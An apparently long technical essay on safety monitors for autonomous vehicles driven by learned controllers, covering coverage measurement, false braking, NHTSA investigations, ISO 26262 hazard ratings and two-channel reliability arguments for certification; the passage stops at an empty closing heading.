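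Assumptions about other drivers can fail just as easily. In Sarwar's case study, the car ahead never changes speed, so the proof, though correct, doesn't cover a car ahead that brakes. If the monitored car can brake at 6 m/s², the formula allows it to travel at 23.5 m/s when it is 40 m behind. If the car ahead then brakes to a stop at 8 m/s² and the monitored car brakes at the same moment, they end up 6 m apart instead of 10 m. If the monitored car's brakes take 0.3 s to respond, it hits the car ahead at about 3.6 m/s.

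### Checking the assumptions while driving

Designers can choose pessimistic values, but the car then keeps larger gaps and brakes earlier. They can also have the car check its assumptions as it drives. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) explains that ModelPlex can produce two monitors. The controller monitor checks whether the proof allows a command. The model monitor checks whether the car's observed motion matches the equations in the proof. If the car slows at 4 m/s² when the model requires at least 6, the model monitor can detect the difference.

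For emergency braking, that warning may come too late. Drivers and automated cars seldom brake at 6 m/s² in ordinary traffic, so the car may not detect that it can't until it is already braking for an obstacle as hard as the road allows. The check is more useful if the car can estimate the road's grip earlier and slow down, which brings its braking distance back down before an obstacle appears. A monitor that holds a car at a junction rarely has this problem, because the brakes are already on and the monitor can detect whether the car moves.

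The designer must also decide what happens when an assumption fails. The shielding method that Prebet's team used normally checks commands only when the traffic behaves as the model predicts. Their simulator departed from the model so often that this rule would have switched off the shield in most situations. The team therefore dropped most of the model check and tested only whether the car was still in the proved safe set. A monitor on a real road should keep intervening when its model is wrong. It can lower the speed or widen the gap, even though the original proof no longer guarantees the result.

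A strict check can intervene too often. Lin and colleagues found that small disturbances made it hard for a car to always satisfy a proved long-term condition. They added a short-term check using reachability analysis, which calculates every position the car could occupy over a limited period.

| Short-term check | Long-term check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The network drives, and the monitor stores the state as a target for recovery |
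| Passes | Fails | The network continues, and the monitor looks for a safe state to return to |
| Fails | Either result | The fallback steers the car towards the stored safe state |

The two checks complement each other. Reachability analysis can handle a more detailed model of the car and, in this design, checks for obstacles and the edge of the track, but its guarantee covers only the period it calculates. Theorem proving is done mostly in advance and its guarantee has no time limit, but the proved condition covers only whether the car can reach its next waypoint at the right speed. Lin's team tested the combination on a simulated model racing car. They used only the controller monitor from ModelPlex and assumed that its model was accurate within a tolerance, so the experiment didn't test the model monitor. The recovery also depends on finding a safe state among a limited number of samples,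 so it may fail.

A model monitor can't detect an obstacle that the sensors miss. In the running example, the car would accelerate at 1 m/s² exactly as the equations predict until it crashed. Probabilistic model checking addresses this by including sensor errors in the model. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) describes how a probabilistic model checker calculates the probability that a car avoids a collision, instead of giving a yes-or-no result. The calculation grows quickly with the number of states, so the paper simplifies it by assuming that some states are always at least as safe as others. A state with a larger gap at the same speed would be an example. If the assumption holds, the simplified result provably doesn't overstate safety.

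How often the monitor fails depends on how the sensor errors occur. In the running example, the monitor has about 0.8 s, or eight readings, between the obstacle's appearance at 60 m and the last moment to brake. Suppose each reading has a 10% chance of missing the obstacle. If the misses are independent, all eight readings miss it once in 100 million approaches. If a miss lasts for the whole approach, perhaps because the sensor can't detect that kind of object, the monitor fails once in ten approaches. The designer can't prove which figure is closer to the truth, and so has to measure how often the errors occur and how long they last.

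## Measuring what the monitor adds and what it costs

Besides sensor errors, a designer has to measure the monitor's effect on how often the car crashes, how often it brakes unnecessarily and how long its trips take. The designer has to get these figures from simulation and from driving on the road, because a proof doesn't provide them.

### What to count

A monitor's benefit depends on its coverage, the probability that it intervenes in time once the controller has created a hazard or failed to handle one. A monitor can detect a hazard and still not prevent the crash. In the running example, a monitor that blocks the acceleration at 60 m has detected the obstacle, but the car still hits it at about 19.5 m/s. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) therefore measure coverage by outcome, dividing the number of crashes the monitor prevents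 by the number the controller would cause without it.

The costs come mainly from false interventions, and they differ between a monitor that brakes and one that blocks.

| Measure | Monitor that brakes | Monitor that blocks commands |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the controller's crashes that braking prevents | Share of the controller's crashes that refusing the command prevents |
| False interventions per kilometre | Braking with no hazard | Refusing a safe command |
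| Harm per false intervention | Mostly collisions from behind | Usually none, unless the car has to accelerate to get clear |
| Lost progress or comfort | Jolts, and time lost by slowing down | Time lost behind slower traffic or waiting for a gap |

If a monitor wrongly blocks a lane change and the car spends two minutes behind a truck at 15 m/s instead of driving at 20 m/s, the trip takes 30 s longer. A passenger may not notice one delay, but a monitor that blocks every second lane change makes the car noticeably slower than the traffic around it.

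The first three measures combine into one figure. Let *h* be the number of hazards the controller creates per kilometre, *c* the coverage, *f* the number of false interventions per kilometre, and *k* the probability that a false intervention causes a crash. The car then has

*h*(1 − *c*) + *fk*

crashes per kilometre, and the monitor reduces crashes only if *hc* > *fk*. This assumes that every missed hazard ends in a crash and that all crashes are equally bad, so a designer would normally weight them by severity.

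### Coverage depends on the controller

Terrosi's team rejects the shortcut of measuring a monitor's coverage, *c*, once and reusing it after each change to the controller, because the coverage changes with the controller. If it stayed constant, a developer could estimate the new crash rate by multiplying the new hazard rate by 1 − *c*. This would take much less driving than counting crashes directly, because hazards are far more common than crashes.

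Suppose, for example, that a monitor prevents every crash with an obstacle visible from at least 60 m and half of the crashes with obstacles that first appear closer. Suppose also that further training reduces the controller's hazards from one per 10,000 km to one per 100,000 km.

| Per million kilometres | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards with the obstacle visible from 60 m | 98 | 6 |
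| Hazards with the obstacle appearing closer | 2 | 4 |
| Hazards the monitor catches | 99 | 8 |
| Hazards the monitor misses | 1 | 2 |
| Coverage | 99% | 80% |

After training, the controller is ten times safer than before, but the monitored car is only half as safe, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Training has removed most of the mistakes that the monitor could correct, and the remaining ones are harder for it to correct.

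Coverage can fall without making the car less safe. If training had removed only easy hazards and left the two difficult ones, the monitor would still miss one per million kilometres. The car becomes less safe here because the number of difficult hazards has doubled. The improved controller may be creating them by driving past parked vans faster. With a tenth as many hazards overall, the share missed can grow tenfold before the car is worse off, so the break-even coverage in this example is 90%.

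A general test set would give the wrong coverage for both controllers. If nine in ten obstacles in the set are visible from 60 m, the measured coverage is 95%, which is too low for the controller before training and far too high for the controller after training. The developer has to let the controller under test drive, record the hazards it creates, and measure the monitor's coverage on those hazards.

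Measuring the monitor's coverage, the share of hazards it catches, gets harder as the controller improves, because there are fewer hazards to count. If an earlier controller creates 100 hazards in a million kilometres and the monitor catches 99, the 95% confidence interval for its coverage runs from about 95% to almost 100%. If a later controller creates only ten over the same distance and the monitor catches eight, the interval runs from 44% to 97%. A developer can collect more hazards in simulation, as long as the same controller produces them.

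A better controller also makes false interventions matter more. If the monitor brakes needlessly once every 100 km and one in 1,000 of those stops causes a crash, it causes ten crashes per million kilometres. That is far fewer than the 99 it prevents with the earlier controller, but more than the eight it prevents with the later one, so a car with the later controller would have fewer crashes without the monitor.

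### A safer controller in a less safe car

Terrosi's team looked for this effect in the CARLA simulator. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning drove the car, and the team saved it at five stages of training. The monitor used no machine learning and relied on lidar, which the controller did not use. It estimated the relative speed of objects ahead from two consecutive scans and applied the emergency brakes when an object came within the braking distance. It did this as an active intervention, without a blocking stage first.

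The team built 150 trips, each from a different starting point through 15 other locations. It ran each trip at four levels of traffic, from 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles up to 60 pedestrians and 30 vehicles, with four random variations at each level. Every version of the controller drove all 2,400 scenarios without the monitor until it crashed or arrived.

The team then replayed each recorded trip with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last 2 s before the recorded crash, and counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. Letting the monitor brake throughout the trip would have spoiled the comparison, because an early false alarm could slow the car so that it never met the hazard.

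The table shows the averages over the four traffic levels.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.17 |

The monitor made every version of the controller safer, and the monitored car was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1. But it was safest at stage 2. Without the monitor, the stage 5 controller crashed 31% less often than the stage 2 controller, but with it, the stage 5 controller crashed 13% more often. Coverage at stage 5 would have had to be about 63% to match the monitored car's crash rate at stage 2.

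The difference was largest with twice the usual number of vehicles, where the stage 5 controller alone had 26% fewer crashes and the complete car had 18% more. A developer who reused the coverage measured at stage 2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre at stage 5, 39% below the actual rate of 0.174.

These controllers drove very poorly, and even the best crashed about every 2.4 km. The paper gives no margins of error, and in the lightest traffic the complete car was only 4% worse at stage 5 than at stage 2, which could be chance. It also follows only one course of training. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, and say it may be common or rare in real cars. Showing that it can occur is enough to rule out a safety argument that assumes constant coverage. They conclude that developers have to assess the controller and monitor together after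 every change, which has consequences for approval.

The experiment also doesn't measure crashes caused by the monitor, because the monitor could brake only when a crash was already about to happen. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation's time steps. At ten steps a second, that is one such step every 10 to 25 s on average, and a car that braked at each of them would be undriveable. Terrosi and colleagues also point out that a controller could learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely on its own but that make the monitor brake dangerously.

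### What monitors have added to learned drivers

Most other experiments compare a learned driver with and without a monitor at a single stage of training. In *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* (2019), Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues trained two small networks to follow another car on a simulated motorway. The networks imitated the simulator's built-in driver, which kept a gap of 2 s. One had three layers of 50 neurons. The team made the other deliberately weak, with a single layer of ten, so that the monitor would have something to correct.

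The monitor consisted of two "safety cages", one based on the time gap to the car ahead and one on the time to collision. When either indicated danger, the cages set a minimum for the brakes. If −1 is full braking and +1 is full throttle, the car's command was

*y* = min(*y*_network, *y*_cages).

Under the formula, the car brakes even if the network outputs a throttle command. This is active intervention, although the formula looks like a limit on the network.

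Each configuration drove for ten hours on roads with varying grip, and about once an hour the car ahead braked hard. The training data contained neither slippery roads nor emergency braking.

| Configuration | Crashes in 10 hours | Commands changed by the cages | Smallest time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network with cages | 0 | 0 | 1.74 s |
| Small network alone | 6 | – | 0 s |
| Small network with cages | 0 | 360 | 0.78 s |
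| Small network after retraining, with cages | 0 | 198 | 1.15 s |

When the car ahead braked hard, the small network began to slow down and then accelerated into it. The cages prevented these crashes with little intervention, changing 360 commands over a total of 14.4 s. But preventing six crashes is weak evidence of high coverage. Even if the cages faced the same six hazards, their true coverage could still be about 60%. The test does not measure their coverage with the larger network, because that network never needed them.

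The team retrained the network with the cages' corrections added to the training data, so that it learned to brake where the cages had braked. This takes less work than having a human driver label the network's mistakes, and it nearly halved the number of corrections. It also removes exactly the hazards that the cages can detect. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on a monitor's alerts would make coverage fall faster. The 2019 experiment can't answer that because it had no hazards that the cages couldn't detect. The only possible crash was with the car ahead, and both the network and the cages used the simulator's measurements of that car.

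Later monitors do much more of the driving. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested one, *ARGUS*, on three published end-to-end networks, TCP, UniAD and VAD. ARGUS predicts how the car and everything around it will move over the next 3 s. If four of the last five checks predict a collision or a missed stop signal, a rule-based driver takes over the steering and speed. The network gets control back after 20 clear checks in a row. ARGUS also takes over when the car has stopped for no reason, and steers it around whatever is in the way. These are all active interventions, and some of them make the car go faster.

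The main test used 220 short routes in CARLA, each with a difficult situation. The team ran ARGUS once with its own camera-based perception and once with exact data from the simulator.

| Network | Collisions per km, alone | With ARGUS | With ARGUS and exact data | Routes completed without a violation, alone | With ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 15% | 33% |
| UniAD | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 14% | 40% |
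| VAD | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 17% | 39% |

ARGUS improved progress as well as safety. The cars covered 72% to 84% of the average route with it, compared with 52% to 69% without it, and needless stops fell by three quarters. A monitor that can only block commands or brake could not have achieved this, because it cannot get a stalled car moving again.

On 20 longer routes, collisions fell by about two thirds with ARGUS, but no network completed any route without a violation, whether or not ARGUS was running. On average, the cars covered at most about 9% of the route.

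ARGUS took over before 94% of the violations, but collisions on the short routes fell by only about half. The 94% figure measures only detection. Exact data raised detection to 97% and still left about four collisions per kilometre, so better sensing alone would not have prevented the remaining collisions. The paper argues that, with accurate perception, its rule-based driver is mathematically guaranteed not to run into anything ahead of it. Either that guarantee doesn't cover most of these collisions, or its assumptions didn't hold in the simulator.

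Some of those assumptions would not hold on a road either. The rule-based driver's settings include braking at 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can deliver. With cameras, each check took about 0.37 s of computing, mostly for another neural network to build a picture of the surroundings. If a real car travelling at 20 m/s ran four such checks one after another, it would cover almost 30 m before ARGUS took over.

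The monitor that Tsai and Hariri tested blocks commands that would endanger the car or its mission, then takes control with a fallback that follows the lane and slows down. Their runs with corrupted commands used a rule-based planner. In those runs, the monitor raised the share of completed missions from 44% to 73%, with 108 runs per method.

Only a small additional test, with 36 runs per method, used a learned driver. The driver completed 28% of its missions without a monitor, 25% with a monitor that checked only for immediate dangers such as collisions, and 75% with the mission-level monitor. The margins of error are about 15 percentage points, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain.

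The monitor failed in 30 of the main runs, and in all 30 it had already activated the fallback. The car violated a driving-safety limit in 24 of them, and dense traffic contributed to 21. Rejecting the command was easier than driving safely afterward, and most of the remaining failures came from what the car did after the rejection. The experiment doesn't include a version that only blocks commands, so it can't separate the gain from blocking from the gain from the fallback.

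### Sensitivity and false interventions

A designer can raise coverage by making the monitor more sensitive, but the extra interventions can do more harm than good. Wang and colleagues tested ARGUS with UniAD on ten short routes, varying the number of positive checks required before ARGUS takes over.

| Positive checks needed | Share of violations preceded by a takeover | Share of takeovers that were necessary | Routes completed without a violation |
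|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 of 5 | 100% | 67% | 60% |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | 57% | 20% |
| 8 of 10 | 50% | 60% | 20% |

The most sensitive setting missed no hazards but completed half as many routes as the best setting. The least sensitive settings did worst because they missed hazards. The intermediate settings therefore look best, but the percentages could be based on as few as six hazards. A designer would need far more routes to choose between three checks and four.

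Besides being made more sensitive, a monitor can catch more hazards by predicting further ahead. Tsai and Hariri varied how far ahead their monitor predicted. When it predicted one step ahead, it activated the fallback almost 17 times per run and the car completed 52% of its missions. With four steps, it activated the fallback about five times per run and the car completed 72%. The longer prediction let the monitor reject a bad command while the car could still recover, so there were fewer emergencies later.

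They also measured false rejections, which few other papers report. On trips without faults, the monitor rejected 1% of acceptable commands when it looked one step ahead, 8% at four steps, 11% at six and 2% at eight. The drop at eight has no obvious explanation, and the rates of completed missions also vary irregularly, which suggests that there were few fault-free trips.

All these figures depend on how a false intervention is defined. Wang and colleagues count a takeover as necessary if it comes within 3 s before a violation, while Terrosi and colleagues allow 2 s, which they chose for a top speed of 50 km/h. In the running example, a monitor that brakes as soon as the obstacle appears does so 2.8 s before the impact, which would be necessary under the 3 s rule but false under the 2 s rule. Short windows also count against a monitor that acts early and gently, although that is often the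 better design. Rerunning the trip without the intervention is a fairer test, because it shows directly whether the car would have crashed.

### Needless braking on public roads

Simulations rarely model injuries to people in the cars behind, so evidence about the harm of false interventions has to come from real roads. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated needless braking by several makes of car.

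Cruise's record comes closest to measuring harm per intervention. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), the company's robotaxis braked hard 7,632 times in the data the agency examined and contributed to ten crashes, or about one crash for every 760 hard-braking events. Four of the ten crashes injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

The harm per *false* intervention may be higher, because NHTSA selected events by measures such as the rate of deceleration and didn't judge whether the braking was appropriate. If only one event in ten was unnecessary and all the crashes came from those, the rate would be one crash per 76 unnecessary events. NHTSA also reviewed cases where cars stopped and didn't move again, and found no crashes or injuries among them. This gives some support to fallbacks that leave a car stationary, though NHTSA adds that the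 risk depends heavily on where the car stops.

Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its US cars in August 2024, and NHTSA closed its investigation the same month. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) gives three possible causes of the unexpected braking. The software could mispredict the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind, the car's sensors could lose precision at such short range, or the software could respond to a danger ahead that wasn't there. Cruise had told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. In an attachment, Cruise (2024) said it disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and had filed the recall to settle the matter.

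Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar problem. Zoox reports that in April 2024 one of its test cars in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating to overtake the car hit it from behind. Another motorcycle hit the back of a Zoox car in San Francisco four days later. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions in part to the cars' hard braking. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries.

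Zoox filed a recall for 258 vehicles on 13 March 2025, and NHTSA closed the investigation on 31 March. Every affected driverless car had already received new software by 7 November 2024 (NHTSA, 2025).

These crashes qualify the earlier calculation, which treated being hit from behind as the lesser harm. It is the lesser harm when both vehicles are cars of similar weight, but when a motorcycle hits a braking car, most of the harm falls on the rider, who had no part in the controller's mistake.

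The largest investigation, into sudden braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, ended without a recall. NHTSA opened it in February 2022, when its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) listed 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) gives final figures of 25,900 reports and 695,000 cars. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph (4.5 to 9 m/s) within 1 to 3 s at motorway speed, with nothing ahead of them. Part of the pattern matched Tesla's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

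NHTSA identified no collisions. Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes. After software updates in early 2022, reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring action, citing the low hazard. It said the closure was not a finding that the cars have no defect.

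Tesla's cars had a driver who could cancel needless braking, so their record doesn't show that such braking is harmless in a driverless car. The record also can't be compared directly with Cruise's, because it comes from owners' complaints, which miss many events that a company's own logs would include.

None of these documents identifies a separate safety monitor as the cause. NHTSA attributes the braking of the Cruise and Zoox cars to the automated driving system as a whole. It says the Tesla problem was distinct from automatic emergency braking, which watches for collisions whether a person or the software is driving. The three records therefore show the effects needless braking can have, but not how often monitors cause it.

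Automatic emergency braking is the closest thing to a safety monitor that millions of people already use, although it usually monitors a human driver. NHTSA has investigated Honda's version for braking without cause. When NHTSA extended its inquiry into the CR-V and Accord in April 2024, it had reports of 47 alleged crashes and 93 alleged incidents with injuries. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, from January 2025, covers about 295,000 Insight and Passport cars, with 475 reports and three alleged crashes. These are allegations, not findings, but they suggest that a simple, separate system can also brake without cause.

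### Blocked commands leave little trace

Road records contain much less about monitors that block commands. A passenger stuck behind a slow truck because the monitor blocked a lane change is unlikely to complain to a regulator, and may not realise that the monitor intervened. NHTSA learns of many automated-driving crashes through an order that requires companies to report them. The order doesn't cover a blocked command with no crash, and even one of the four Zoox collisions fell outside its terms.

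If a block contributes to a crash, the crash report may not show it. Suppose a monitor blocks a car's command to accelerate out of a junction and another vehicle hits the car. The report would describe a slow car and a side collision. An investigator would find the blocked command only in the company's internal logs.

The public record also omits almost all successful interventions. When a monitor blocks a command to pull out in front of a cyclist, the cyclist rides past and nobody files a report. Nobody can calculate coverage from a record that contains some of the monitor's failures and almost none of its successes. The absence of recalls over blocked commands is likewise only weak evidence that blocking is safe.

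A company can fill most of this gap for its own fleet by logging every refused command, with the positions and speeds of everything the car had detected, and simulating what would have happened without the refusal. A refusal counts towards coverage if the simulated car crashes, and as a false intervention if it doesn't. Before letting a monitor intervene, the company can also run it silently in cars on the road and log which commands it would have refused. Both methods depend on how well the simulator predicts other drivers' reactions. Those reactions are hardest to predict during lane changes and merges, which are also the commands a monitor is most likely to block.

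## Making the case for certification

A company with good measurements still has to persuade an assessor or regulator that its car is safe enough for public roads. Many developers would like to certify only the monitor to a high standard, so that the learned controller, which nobody knows how to verify, does not have to meet that standard.

### The argument and its premises

ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in a car's electronics and software, grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). QM, the level below A, requires only ordinary quality management. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* notes that components at higher levels cost more to develop, so carmakers want as few of them as possible. The standard lets a designer divide a requirement between two components. In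 the most uneven division, the monitor keeps the whole ASIL D requirement and the controller only has to meet QM.

Aviation has a milder precedent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) report in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that aircraft guidelines allow a system of the highest level, A, to consist of a Level C operational channel and a Level A monitor. The operational channel must still be certified, but to a lower standard.

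The case for certifying a learned driving controller with a safety monitor holds only if the monitor fails independently of the controller, catches enough of its dangerous errors, and intervenes safely.

ISO 26262 permits the division only between sufficiently independent components, and putting them on separate computers doesn't establish their independence. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers managed the fuel pumps, and the one that seemed healthier was in control, but a fault kept its correct commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer discarded that alarm unless both pump computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. A car's developers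 would repeat the mistake if they let the monitor brake only when the controller reports a fault.

Coverage is difficult to claim in advance because it changes with the controller, as Terrosi's team showed. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions, and a network that misreads a scene hasn't malfunctioned in that sense, because it is working as trained. So a monitor can meet ASIL D and still fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing. A monitor that uses the RSS distance formula can fail in the same way, since RSS assumes that the car detects every road user. A controller developed at QM also comes with little evidence that it will follow the rules the monitor doesn't check, such as stopping at red lights.

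American Airlines Flight 903 shows how an intervention can be unsafe even when the monitor works as designed. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of this Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor checked the aircraft's data connections for implausible readings, and its designers had classed any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the connection, and the main displays went blank for a while when the pilots needed them to regain control.

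A monitor that keeps a stationary car from pulling into traffic meets the requirement for a safe intervention almost automatically. If the monitor brakes a car travelling at 20 m/s, the designer has to show that the intervention is safe, starting with what happens when the monitor is wrong.

### Rating the monitor's own faults

In an ISO 26262 hazard analysis, the designer takes each possible fault, imagines it in different driving situations, and rates the result on three scales.

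| Scale | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | E1: very rare situations | E4: more than 10% of driving time |
| Controllability | C1: at least 99% of the people involved could avoid the harm | C3: fewer than 90% could |

E2 means less than 1% of driving time, and E3 means 1% to 10%. The standard gives the resulting levels in a table, which can be reproduced by adding the class numbers for severity, exposure and controllability: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A fault that can't injure anyone is S0 and needs no level.

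The next table applies the method to a driverless car whose monitor either blocks a harmless acceleration or brakes hard for no reason. The ratings are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably rate some of them one class higher or lower.

| Fault and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses acceleration on an open road | S0 | E4 | – | None |
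| Refuses acceleration as the car crosses a junction | S3 | E3 | C2 | B |
| Refuses acceleration on a level crossing | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |
| Brakes hard with a car 20 m behind | S1 | E4 | C3 | B |
| Brakes hard with a motorcycle close behind | S3 | E3 | C3 | C |
| Brakes hard with a truck close behind | S3 | E3 | C3 | C |

Nobody in a driverless car can override the monitor, so controllability depends on the other road users. A driver approaching the junction can usually brake for a car that is crossing too slowly, which justifies C2. A truck driver following the car has less chance of avoiding a collision. Suppose the car and a truck 25 m behind it are both travelling at 25 m/s when the monitor brakes at 6 m/s². If the truck driver reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s², the truck hits the car at a relative speed of about 12 m/s. Because the truck is much heavier, the car takes nearly all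 of the change in speed.

Needless braking is therefore rated ASIL C. If the car spends more than a tenth of its time with trucks or motorcycles close behind, exposure rises to E4 and the rating to ASIL D. ASIL B calls for hardware that detects or tolerates 90% of the faults that could cause the hazard by themselves. The figure is 97% for C and 99% for D, and D also limits dangerous random hardware failures to fewer than one per 100 million hours.

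The difference between B and C matters less than how common the dangerous situations are. Braking needlessly is dangerous almost whenever somebody follows closely, but needlessly refusing to accelerate is dangerous in only a few places, which the designer can list and deal with separately.

A level crossing is the clearest of these places. Suppose the car enters one at 3 m/s in slow traffic. To clear it, the car must travel 17 m, which is the 12 m crossing plus the car's own 5 m length. If it accelerates at 1 m/s², this takes about 3.6 s. If the monitor blocks the acceleration and the car coasts, it stops after 15 m with its rear 2 m still on the crossing.

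The exposure rating can also be misleading here. A rare situation makes harm unlikely if the fault occurs at a random moment, but the crossing itself may cause the fault, for example if the monitor mistakes a lowering barrier beside the car for an obstacle ahead. The fault then occurs just when it is dangerous, so low exposure gives no protection. A designer who finds such a link should treat the refusal as rigorously as needless braking.

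The designer could also let the car enter a crossing only if it can leave without accelerating. At 5 m/s, a coasting car clears the 17 m in less than 4 s if there is room on the far side. Alternatively, the designer could suspend the refusal while the car is on the crossing. The monitor would then need the car's position, so the map and positioning would need as much rigour as the monitor.

The monitor can also fail to brake when it should. If the monitor is certified in place of the controller, this fault takes the full rating of the controller's hazard, which is likely ASIL D for driving into a pedestrian or a stopped vehicle. Measures that reduce needless braking can make this fault more likely. For example, a monitor that brakes only when lidar and radar agree will brake needlessly on fewer occasions, but a failure of either sensor will stop it from braking at all. The safety case therefore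 needs separate evidence on needless braking and on failure to brake.

### The "possibly perfect" channel

Littlewood and Rushby's work gives this kind of argument a mathematical basis. It grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it contains no faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might plausibly claim that it has no design faults.

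For two ordinary channels, an assessor can't multiply the failure probabilities to find how often both will fail. If each fails on one demand in 1,000, the pair will generally fail together on more than one demand in a million, because some demands are difficult for both. The result for a simple second channel avoids this problem by using a different probability for that channel. Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let *p*B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

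The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ *p*A × *p*B.

If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. The 1% is the chance that B contains a flaw, not the share of hazards it misses. If a company developed 100 such channels with the same care, about one would be flawed, and the calculation treats that one as useless.

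An assessor doesn't know *p*A and *p*B exactly, and a doubt about one may carry over to the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts into an extra term, *C*, the probability of a cause that defeats both channels:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ *C* + *p*A × *p*B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for *C*, which is also the limit British nuclear assessors recommend for common causes. That value raises the bound in the example from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Common causes account for ten elevenths of the bound, so improving either channel would hardly change it. A company that quotes one in a million for its car has to explain why no cause could affect both channels.

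An alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo makes no assumption about how the two doubts are related. An assessor might be 95% confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement on B from perfect to "quasi-perfect", which allows a failure probability too small to matter in practice.

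Unlike Sizewell's second channel, a driving monitor watches a system that works continuously. For this arrangement, Littlewood and Rushby replace *p*A with the controller's rate of dangerous failures and *C* with the rate of failures in shared mechanisms, such as common sensors. They expect good design to make the shared part small. This is harder in a car, where fog or low sun can impair several kinds of sensor at once.

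Perception also limits the claim that a monitor is perfect. On Flight 903, a fast roll was a poor sign of a failed connection. Littlewood and Rushby therefore apply "perfect" only to the monitor's response to the condition it checks. How well that condition matches the real hazard varies from one occasion to the next, so it has to be measured as a reliability. A program that brakes whenever lidar points lie within the braking distance may be perfect, but if the lidar returns no points from one obstacle in 100, the monitor still misses about 1% of hazards.

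### Unneeded activation

Littlewood and Rushby call a missed intervention a Type 1 failure and an unneeded one a Type 2 failure, and they analyse the two separately. Only the monitor can cause a Type 2 failure, so the controller's reliability gives no protection against it. The rate is at most

*M*₂ + *F* × *p*B₂,

where *M*₂ is the rate of false alarms from shared mechanisms, *p*B₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, and *F* is how often it would raise false alarms if it were.

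A monitor also has far more opportunities to intervene unnecessarily than to miss a needed intervention. If it checks the road ten times a second and the controller creates one hazard every 1,000 hours, the monitor should intervene on only one in 36 million checks. Littlewood and Rushby consider a 10⁻³ chance of imperfection low enough to usefully reduce missed interventions. For unneeded interventions, they ask for about 10⁻⁶, unless a false alarm does little harm or extensive testing has already shown that *F* is small.

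A modest claim is therefore enough in most places for a monitor that only blocks commands. A monitor that brakes needs stronger evidence that it won't brake without cause, which is consistent with the hazard analysis.

Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor of the fuel distribution would have worked well on the A340, because a false alarm would only have made the pilots run through a checklist. They conclude that the kind of monitor used on Flight 903 was probably the wrong design altogether. Likewise, if a car's sensor can't distinguish obstacles from steam, better software won't make it a suitable basis for hard braking.

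### What the standards and regulations require

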